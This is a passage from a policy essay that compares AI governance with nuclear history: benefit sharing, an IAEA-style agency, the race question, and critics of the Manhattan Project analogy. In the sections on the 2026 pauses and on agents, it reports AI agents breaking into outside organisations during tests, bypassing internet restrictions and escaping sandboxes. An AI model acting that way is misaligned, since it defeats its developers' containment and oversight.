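| Training for engineers | No | Yes, but slowly |

Access to a hosted model is the safest option for the giver. If a hospital in Ghana used an American model to read scans, the developer could stop the service as soon as Ghana's government broke its promise. But Ghana might hesitate to rely on the model, because a future American president could threaten to switch off the hospital's system in a quarrel over trade. Washington has already suspended its technology deal with Britain because trade talks were going slowly.

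Model weights resemble CIRUS. Once a government has a copy and enough chips to run it, the supplier has lost control and can rely only on a promise of peaceful use. Chips fall between CIRUS and Tarapur. They keep working after a dispute with the supplier, as CIRUS did, but they fall behind newer chips within a few years, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying.

Reserved capacity for inference (running a finished model) may be the best compromise. A data centre in Ghana could keep medical records in the country and give local users a reliable service, while an American company managed the machines and kept the model's weights encrypted. The company would have to detect anyone using the chips to train a model instead. O'Keefe hopes future chips could block certain uses themselves, but calls this speculative.

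Money would let a poor country meet needs that might be more urgent than AI, such as clinics or support for people who had lost their jobs to automation. But money is difficult to tie to restraint, and rich countries have often failed to deliver the aid they promised. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries feel the IAEA's benefit-sharing fell short of its aims.

### An IAEA for AI

Several AI leaders, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have cited the IAEA as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The agency appeals to them partly because it both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work.

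Belfield, whose plan for an allied AI project is described in the previous section, would give an International AI Agency the same two jobs, helping countries gain access to AI and checking that their governments regulate frontier developers properly. The agency could begin with the testing institutes that several governments already have, agree on common safeguards, and later try out audits and inspections of data centres.

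He would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that passed its checks could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have its own identity number in a registry. If a country bought 20,000 chips, auditors could pick a few hundred at random each year and ask to see them. They would almost certainly catch a smuggler who had moved a quarter of the chips abroad, unless the owner could produce fakes or borrow chips from another site for the day.

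Inspectors who found AI chips could not tell by looking at them whether they were used to run a translation service or to train a model that finds weaknesses in banks' computers. Uranium is easier to inspect, because an IAEA inspector can weigh it and measure how enriched it is. Belfield proposes adding usage reports and, eventually, features inside the chips that could help inspectors find out how the chips are used, but nobody has shown that such features would withstand a determined government.

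*Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, identifies a more basic difficulty. A bargain of this kind needs a line between what members may have and what they must give up. Nuclear inspectors can use enrichment levels, but AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, and the same model may help a chemist design a drug or a poison. The paper suggests drawing the line at dangerous capabilities. Developers would promise in advance to stop or add protections if tests showed that a model could do a specified harmful thing.

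Such "if-then" commitments would let a country keep most uses of AI, so it would need less compensation for joining. Their weakness is that they rely on tests. A developer might miss a capability that a more skilled user later finds, and a government might not test a model it wanted to keep. Inspectors would also need access to the model itself, which governments and companies would resist more strongly than a count of their chips.

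*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework* (AI Frontiers) rejects the IAEA comparison altogether. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel that works because its members control essential materials. It argues that chips would be a poor basis for such a cartel because smugglers have taken many to China, Chinese firms are learning to make their own, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) also argues that the two technologies are too different for the model to transfer.

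The cartel argument is persuasive about ordinary AI. A country excluded from the agreement loses little if a free model does nearly everything a business needs and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. The argument is less persuasive about frontier AI, because training the most powerful systems still takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and smuggling enough to fill a large data centre is much harder than smuggling a few thousand. An agency might therefore slow the spread of the most dangerous new systems by months or a few years. That could be worthwhile, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has achieved much more with nuclear weapons.

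### What Washington was offering

American policy came closest to the nuclear model in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a three-tier rule on AI exports. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the rule covered the storage of advanced model weights as well as chips. It was looser than the "strategy of control" described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which would keep the best AI within a small club of American allies. Most countries could still buy some chips under the January rule. But its main purpose was to keep chips and weights secure and away from China. A country in the middle tier could not earn unlimited access by promising to regulate AI or by giving up a frontier project.

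After withdrawing the rule, the Trump administration turned to promoting sales. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models, software and security. That November the department allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it began reviewing proposed sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

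None of this was benefit sharing in O'Keefe's sense. The buyers pay commercial prices, and the conditions protect American technology without limiting what the buyers may build. Both Gulf states have plans for their own advanced models and did not have to give them up. On regulation, Washington asked for almost the opposite of O'Keefe's first commitment, since its Pax Silica statement commits the signatories to favour growth over strict rules.

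In one respect, the policy resembles Atoms for Peace as Eisenhower's officials carried it out. They also used exports to win friends, support American industry and keep customers away from a rival supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* still lists promoting the American nuclear industry among the main goals of 123 agreements, alongside preventing the spread of weapons. But even the first 123 agreements contained a promise not to make bombs, and the AI sales contain no similar promise about dangerous systems.

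### What excluded countries want

Countries without frontier AI have mostly asked for the means to build and run their own systems. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China and sponsored by more than 140 countries, calling for help with AI skills and for a fair, non-discriminatory business environment. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali announced plans for a $60 billion fund for computing, skills and local companies.

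These requests tend to be for the benefits that are hardest for a giver to take back. A government that asks for its own data centre, engineers and models wants to depend less on foreigners, but a bargain over restraint relies on that dependence. Indian officials sought the same independence in the 1950s when they chose a reactor that could run on Indian uranium.

O'Keefe recognises part of this when he says that recipients should be "in the driver's seat" in deciding which benefits they want. They might accept a mixture. For example, African governments could own a regional data centre and train their own staff to run it, while suppliers delivered new chips each year only if inspectors had found no forbidden training runs. The governments would keep what they had already received, and would have a reason to keep their promise for as long as they wanted better chips.

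The arrangement would fail if another supplier offered chips or models without the inspections. When India lost its American fuel, it replaced it with French fuel, and the main suppliers did not agree until 1992 to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. China already gives away strong AI models and presents itself as a supplier with fewer conditions. The United States could ask other countries for restraint in return for AI only if China asked for something similar, as the Soviet Union did when it helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War.

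## Was there a race, and could the project have been stopped?

Anyone who asks other countries to hold back must think those countries would otherwise try to build the technology first. The scientists who started work on the atomic bomb believed, correctly at first, that Germany was trying to build one too. But Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, around the time the US Army took charge of the American project.

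### What the Allies feared and what Germany did

In 1940 Frisch and Peierls warned the British government that no shelter would protect people from a German atomic bomb, and that the best defence would be a threat to retaliate with another. They had good reason to worry, because the German army had been funding uranium research since 1939. According to Ord, German physicists had an experimental reactor that multiplied neutrons by April 1942, three months before the Americans did.

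By then the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. In June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg and his colleagues what they needed. Speer later recalled that they said a bomb would take three or four years and asked for so little money that he offered them more. They continued small-scale reactor research but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Germany could have afforded to do more, since by Ord's account it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

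The Allies knew almost none of this, and they attacked a programme that Germany had already reduced to laboratory work. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant at Vemork that supplied Germany's heavy water. A year later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, killing 14 Norwegian civilians.

British intelligence officers suspected by early 1944 that the German effort was small, but Groves wanted proof. He had created a unit called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and look for German scientists and their papers. In November 1944 the unit's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read documents captured in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. In April 1945 Alsos found the German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, which removed any remaining doubt.

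### Why the work went on

The Strasbourg papers removed the original reason for the project, but the Americans already had another, the war with Japan. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee had discussed where to drop the first bomb. It favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because it thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In 1945 Japan was still fighting, and American commanders were preparing an invasion in which they expected a great many people to die.

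The money already spent was another reason to continue. By the end of 1944 the Engineer District had spent about $1.3 billion, or 68 per cent of its total spending through the end of 1945. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Two months later, as Szilard remembered it, Byrnes told him Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason for dropping the bomb. A better argument for finishing the work was that most of the money had already been spent and a bomb would now take relatively little more.

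Byrnes also told Szilard that the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Europe. Groves said in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after he took charge of the project.

Nobody had the job of asking whether to stop the project. In May 1945 Stimson set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb, and on 1 June the committee recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Oppenheimer recalled that people at Los Alamos never worked harder than after Germany surrendered.

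### Bohr, Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

Niels Bohr expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb whatever the Americans did. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, while the three were still allies and might agree on controls. Churchill saw him in May 1944 and dismissed the idea. Bohr had a much friendlier meeting with Roosevelt in August, and Ord writes that he convinced the president. But less than a month later Roosevelt initialled the Hyde Park note rejecting Bohr's proposal, so he had either changed his mind or merely been polite. Ord argues that telling Stalin would have done little harm, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much those spies had learned, and Stalin might have refused any controls anyway.

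Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after Chadwick told him that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure influenced nobody at the time. He later wrote that others stayed because they were scientifically curious, hoped to shorten the war with Japan, or feared harming their careers.

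The scientists in Chicago had finished most of their work by 1945 and had more time to think about its consequences. In June a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, predicted that other countries would have bombs within a few years. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson.

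The Interim Committee had meanwhile asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, whether a harmless demonstration could end the war. They answered on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to do so.

Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, which he and 69 colleagues signed. They asked him to consider the danger of an arms race before he decided, and not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and still refused them. Ord blames Byrnes for keeping the petition from Truman, but Groves also held it until 1 August, a week after the order to bomb had gone out. Truman never saw it, and Groves later dismissed many of the signers.

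Some of the petitioners' colleagues disagreed with them. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, the largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan, which could have meant bombing a real target, followed by another chance to surrender. Another 37 per cent preferred a demonstration away from Japan, and 15 per cent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective.

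### Could the bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, and that the reaction might then spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea to Compton, who later said it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending human life.

The physicists checked the calculation. The fire could spread only if the nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. They found that the gas always lost energy faster, even under assumptions that favoured the fire. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full argument in August 1946, a year after the first test, and still recommended more work.

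Hendrycks and colleagues report that Compton wanted the test called off if the risk was above three in a million. They would like AI developers to stay near that limit, and fear that competition will push governments to accept a risk of more than 10 per cent. They date the scientists' fear to after Germany's defeat, which is about three years too late. Compton's figure comes from a 1959 magazine interview, so it is better evidence of what he thought a sensible limit would be than of any rule the project followed.

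Ord doubts that the physicists could have known the risk was so low. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work, and they badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that the calculation contained a serious mistake. To keep the total risk below Compton's limit, they would have needed this to be true:

0.01 × chance of disaster if the calculation was wrong < 0.000003

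If there was a mistake, the chance of disaster would have to be below 3 in 10,000, and nobody could estimate it. Serious mistakes did happen. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, that was three times as powerful as they had predicted, because they wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing.

The physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but Ord criticizes how they reached that conclusion. He suggests that the project should have had one team argue against going ahead and another repeat the analysis independently. An AI developer judging whether its own model is safe faces the same temptations and has much less established theory to calculate from.

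### The Baruch Plan

After the war, the US government proposed giving up the bomb. In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers, including Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs, so they wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) explains. The United States would give up its weapons once the controls were working. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. If a country seized the authority's plants, other countries would know and have time to respond.

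Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would ban and destroy all atomic weapons before discussing controls.

Neither government was willing to go first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and stop its bomb programme while the Americans kept their weapons. Gromyko's required the United States to give up its only atomic advantage and trust Stalin to accept inspections later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The talks continued without agreement until the Soviet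 Union tested a bomb in 1949.

A better offer might not have succeeded, because Stalin was already building a bomb as fast as he could. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes can win broad support when people are frightened enough, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". Extracts from their work in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* note that the negotiators of 1946 had all seen what happened to Hiroshima. Governments may have to negotiate over AI without a comparable demonstration.

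### Checking whether there is a race

Belfield, who later proposed the allied AI project, has argued that the Manhattan Project's scientists sincerely but mistakenly believed they were in a race, and that AI researchers could make the same mistake. He compares it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 they learned that it had four, while the United States had about 40. In both cases, he says, Americans sped up the development of a dangerous technology to beat a rival that was not making a comparable effort.

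He would want strong evidence that a rival has a crash programme before anyone starts their own. Intelligence agencies could watch for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, or for unexplained government spending and chip purchases. He also warns that secrecy can let a false belief persist, because the people who might correct it never see the evidence.

Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. Germany did have a programme in 1939, and waiting for certainty could have been disastrous. His case is stronger for late 1944, when the Americans had the evidence and carried on. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as American officials did when they expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than the four years it took to test a bomb.

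### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want to race and argue that those assumptions are reasons not to. Aschenbrenner and others believe that the first country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that governments will come to understand this. If so, China would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower American institutions.

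The American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the work. Better security would not solve the problem, because China may decide that force is its only option if it cannot steal the work.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. They illustrate it with scores, where higher is better:

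| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. On average, the United States scores 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, which is when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

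But the conclusion depends heavily on the scores. Katzke and Futerman also say that governments regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome. If holding back alone scored −20 for the United States instead of 0, it would need to be about 72 per cent sure that China would hold back too. If American leaders preferred winning the race to mutual restraint, no amount of confidence in China would justify holding back. So the two sides mainly disagree about how bad winning would be, which depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on that probability.

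They are also optimistic about inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That expectation seemed more plausible in 2024. By late 2026, companies were developing their most advanced models as commercial products.

### Would rivals sabotage a national project?

Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful about treaties. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that a voluntary pause would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect restraint to come instead from threats of sabotage, in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

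A rival could begin by spying on the project, then bribe an employee to corrupt the training data or hack the system so that the finished model performed badly. Training runs often fail without sabotage, so the developer might not realise that anyone had interfered. If that failed, the rival could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. A single huge government project would be an obvious target. Burying it would not help much, because Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground data centres take three to five times as long to build.

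Barnett and Scher point out that this standoff would be stable only if countries could see each other's projects clearly and reach them. Security would have to keep out terrorists but let in foreign spies, and a government that followed Aschenbrenner's advice would try to keep out both. That could make it less safe, because a rival that could not see what was happening might assume the worst.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments would go so far. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and that it is hard to imagine China bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research. But they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The raid at Vemork shows that governments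 will sabotage a rival's project on incomplete information, though the Allies were already at war with Germany and had little to lose by attacking.

### Is China racing?

Supporters of an American project reply that China may already be racing, whatever Washington does. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign in Chinese leaders' public words or actions that they are trying to get to superintelligence first. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding that the story of a Chinese race was constructed almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits their view, because its main targets are for spreading AI through industry and public services.

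Rendall and colleagues also mention that Washington has allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. This is evidence that American officials are not consistently racing, but it does not show what China would do with the chips.

Other evidence points the other way. DeepSeek's founder has long said that the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said that superintelligence was his company's ultimate aim. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Public statements also would not reveal a secret state programme, although one large enough to compete would need scarce chips that Chinese companies also want.

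Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. If it means a government crash programme to build superintelligence, nobody has shown that China has one, and the United States hasn't announced one. If it means companies competing to build the most capable AI with their governments' encouragement, both countries are in it. Only a race between government programmes would support the case for a Manhattan Project, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could persuade China to start such a programme.

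### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, 2026) and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted outside hacking tests and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, 2026).

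In September another OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause its other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

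So stopping is possible despite competition. OpenAI gave up time, and probably revenue, while its rivals were close behind. But the companies stopped after accidents in their own systems, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted the large training run in August. Google unveiled a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, days after it announced the September pause. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

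The AI companies stopped because they had seen a danger in their own work. Groves had no comparable accident, and he carried on despite evidence that his rival had dropped out. Neither case shows that a government would halt a project while it believed a rival was still going. The Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

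## Where does the comparison fail, and which precedents fit better?

A lesson from the bomb applies to AI only if AI shares the feature the lesson depends on. For example, Groves's planners were right to back several ways of making bomb material because the methods were likely to fail for unrelated reasons. The same policy makes sense for AI if a government can fund research methods that would fail independently, but less sense if they all need the same scarce chips, because one shortage would stop them all.

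Applying this test requires knowing why something happened, which is often a matter of judgement when there is only one case. For example, someone who thinks the Manhattan Project was fast because of Groves will want to find a similar manager, while someone who thinks it was fast because of the war will doubt that any manager could repeat it in peacetime. But the test still rules out comparisons based only on both technologies being powerful and dangerous.

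### No finishing line

The scientists at Los Alamos knew what they had to make, and on 16 July 1945 they found out within seconds whether it worked. Nobody can run an equivalent test for AGI, because specialists disagree about what would count and a model can be excellent at one kind of work and poor at another. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, has asked whether superintelligence would be a turning point like that first explosion. Superintelligence might be one, but people could argue for years about whether it had arrived.

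A government AI project would therefore have no obvious end date. The Army could hand over its work at the end of 1946 because it had built the bomb and the war was over. The managers of an AI project could always say that the next model was the one that mattered, and they might be right. If Congress gave them emergency powers, it would have to decide in advance when those powers ended.

The bombing of Hiroshima also showed the public what the new weapon could do. According to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* article, a Russian version of an American essay from September 2026, AI has had no comparable event. That year's incidents, in which models got out of their test environments, alarmed Washington. But they did little damage and were remote from most people's lives, so they are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs.

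Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, is gloomier. He puts the chance of some kind of AI disaster above 90 per cent, but fears that even one on the scale of Hiroshima would not bring enough cooperation. The failure of the Baruch Plan so soon after Hiroshima supports this fear.

### One weapon or a general-purpose technology

The bomb had one kind of use and one customer, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy as electricity is. AI Frontiers objects that the nuclear analogy puts too much emphasis on weapons and too little on prosperity, and leads people to expect too much control over the spread of models.

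Timing explains part of this difference. Fission also had civilian uses, but in 1942 no hospital or factory depended on it. Roosevelt could put the whole field under the Army and inconvenience only a few physicists and companies. A president who did that to AI would interrupt the work of millions of people. The US government therefore can no longer take control of AI as a whole first and release the civilian uses later, as it did with fission. It might still be able to do this with the next generation of frontier models, because nobody depends on them yet.

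A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists finds nuclear technology and AI "more different than alike", but identifies one fortunate similarity. Both a nuclear explosion and a large language model require a defined technical process and finite physical inputs, so the comparison holds in this respect for controls on chips. The article recommends concentrating on rules of behaviour instead. For example, major countries might promise to limit their use of AI in influence operations and accept responsibility for what their companies do.

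### A product that can act

Los Alamos offers little guidance on containing AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Groves used fences, guards and censors to stop people from taking secrets out, but plutonium could not leave by itself. AI agents have to be kept from escaping as well as protected from thieves. Garton Ash notes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

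Oak Ridge is a better comparison, because the uranium there could have started an accidental chain reaction. But once Feynman had explained the danger, engineers could calculate safe quantities and rely on them, because uranium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is guarding it. An AI agent may find a way around safeguards that worked in an earlier test, so developers have to keep checking them, and this may get harder as models become more capable.

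### When is AGI "a Manhattan Project away"?

Even if a government had spent 40 per cent of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Levin and Maas (2020) use this example in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* to ask when a huge budget could finish the work on AGI.

By 1942 physicists had divided the problem of building the bomb into parts that many teams could work on at once, such as enrichment and metallurgy. Levin and Maas say such a problem has a large "surface area". "Runway" is their term for the period in which money could finish the job. They would consider AGI a Manhattan Project away once an enormous effort could shorten a decade or more of work to a few years. They also consider that there may never be a runway, because one unexpected discovery might suddenly make existing systems much more capable.

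"Roadmap to a Roadmap" (2020) suggested that AI research was probably still approaching the "runway", the stage at which a Manhattan Project-style effort could greatly shorten the time needed to build AGI. It proposed six signs that the field is reaching that stage. The last column of the table applies these signs to late 2026.

| Sign | What would suggest that money could finish the job | Late 2026 |
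|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | A list of tasks that together would produce AGI | Not met, since specialists do not agree on what AGI is |
| Production function | A reliable estimate of how compute, data and training time improve results | Partly met. Developers can predict some improvements, but not when they will reach AGI |
| Capital intensiveness | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare discoveries | Largely met, though developers still compete for a few top researchers |
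| Parallelism | Several independent ways around each obstacle | Partly met. Many companies are trying, but with similar methods |
| Feedback speed | Researchers quickly learn whether an idea works | Largely met for software and mathematics, less so for long projects in the physical world |
| Behaviour of key actors | Companies or governments suddenly spend far more, or policy turns nationalistic | Met by the companies, while governments have sent mixed signals |

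Some developers would dispute the first entry because they expect to build AI that does AI research and let it find the missing steps. Garton Ash reports that experts in Silicon Valley expect such a breakthrough within a couple of years. If they are right, nobody needs a list of sub-problems now. But a government official who asked what to buy would still be told, much as in 2020, to buy more chips and hire more researchers.

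The companies' spending is also weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it goes toward serving today's customers and because investors can be wrong. Levin and Maas themselves mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. DARPA started decades too early on what people would now call AGI.

Their definition of a Manhattan Project for AGI has aged badly. They had in mind 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they thought would be beyond private companies. At the bomb project's peak share of GDP, they estimated, this would cost about $80 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Ten times that, as a share of US GDP in 2025, would be:

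$7,250 billion ÷ $30,800 billion = 23.5 per cent

No government is likely to spend that much on one technology in peacetime. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would add less than a fifth to what the four companies already planned to spend.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the $725 billion is not all going to one project. A single research team has only a small part of the companies' computing power. A government could still give one team ten times as much, but mostly by taking chips from other users. It would need legal authority over existing data centres more than money, and the Defense Production Act gives it only some of that authority.

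### What the critics object to

Within ten days in the autumn of 2026, three writers published essays against the comparison, each with a different objection. The columnist Peggy Noonan's objection is about who was in charge. In *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a *Wall Street Journal* column reprinted in Mint, she writes that the US government started and oversaw the bomb project and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas private companies started AI. She sees no public oversight of AI and no war that would justify the companies' haste. She thinks AI's inventors resemble Dr Frankenstein more than Oppenheimer.

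Altman, a businessman rather than a scientist, has encouraged the comparison. In 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI with about 50 leading researchers, according to 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a Chinese report on Noonan's column.

Noonan is right about the main difference, but she makes the Manhattan Project sound more accountable to the public than it was, given how little Congress knew. She also says the scientists were willing to risk igniting the atmosphere partly to avoid an invasion of Japan, but that was not their concern when they first examined the risk in 1942.

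The economic historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical analogies in general. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people choose comparisons with reassuring endings. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and so underestimate how new their situation is. He thinks "political economy" separates AI from the bomb, meaning the profits, debts and share prices that now depend on AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

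Byrnes worried only about how Congress would react to wasted money, whereas a president who stopped frontier AI would also have to worry about people's savings. This is a strong objection to using the bomb project as a guide to stopping AI. The AI companies' warnings are also harder to interpret than the physicists' were. Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talked about existential risk, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own position.

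Private companies profited from nuclear weapons too. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington worried so that the money would continue. He also points out that the kind of existential danger people now discuss arrived only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. In both private profit and existential danger, the Cold War arms industry is a closer match for AI than wartime Los Alamos.

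In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the nuclear comparison is misdirecting policy, but she finds one part of it useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks both arrangements put too much responsibility on one person. However, a nuclear launch does immediate harm, while the harm from a model depends on what its users do later. A chief executive also has a board, and a president ordering a launch has no equivalent. Still, some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and a similar rule could require a second, independent approval before a company releases a frontier model.

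Others disagree about what governments should do. Noonan's complaint that nobody represents the public could support a government-led project. A critic writing for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, accepts the parallel with the bomb but concludes that a second such project "may well push us over the edge". LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

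### Can a bad match still be useful?

Hatz had answered much of this criticism a year earlier. After reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, she concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives people words for strategic problems, helps them recognize policies that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. People can also learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

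Hatz gives the example of a model by Stafford and colleagues, who combined the logic of an arms race with that of companies competing for a patent. They found that spending on safety could increase the risk, because it might encourage developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Researchers would not have inferred this from arms races alone, because countries don't gain customers by deploying warheads first. Hatz also describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. AI companies in rival countries would probably have the same difficulty if the best way to explain a safety method was to show how their models worked.

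Her conclusion is convincing but limited, because she included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. People who thought the analogy worthless were probably not among the 43. The review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether their recommendations would work. An analogy can also make bad proposals look respectable as easily as good ones. The phrase "Manhattan Project" helped the U.S.-China Commission present a race to AGI as something the country had done before.

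### Five other precedents

Other large projects have some of the features of AI development that the Manhattan Project lacked. The five in the table all achieved much of what they set out to do, so they cannot show how often such projects fail.

| Precedent | Goal | Who paid | Openness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime radar | Many devices for finding aircraft and ships and aiming guns | The US and British governments | Secret during the war; scientists published much of it afterwards | The armed forces used a series of improving models |
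| Apollo | A person on the Moon and safely back by the end of the 1960s | Congress | Mostly public | First landing in July 1969, last in December 1972 |
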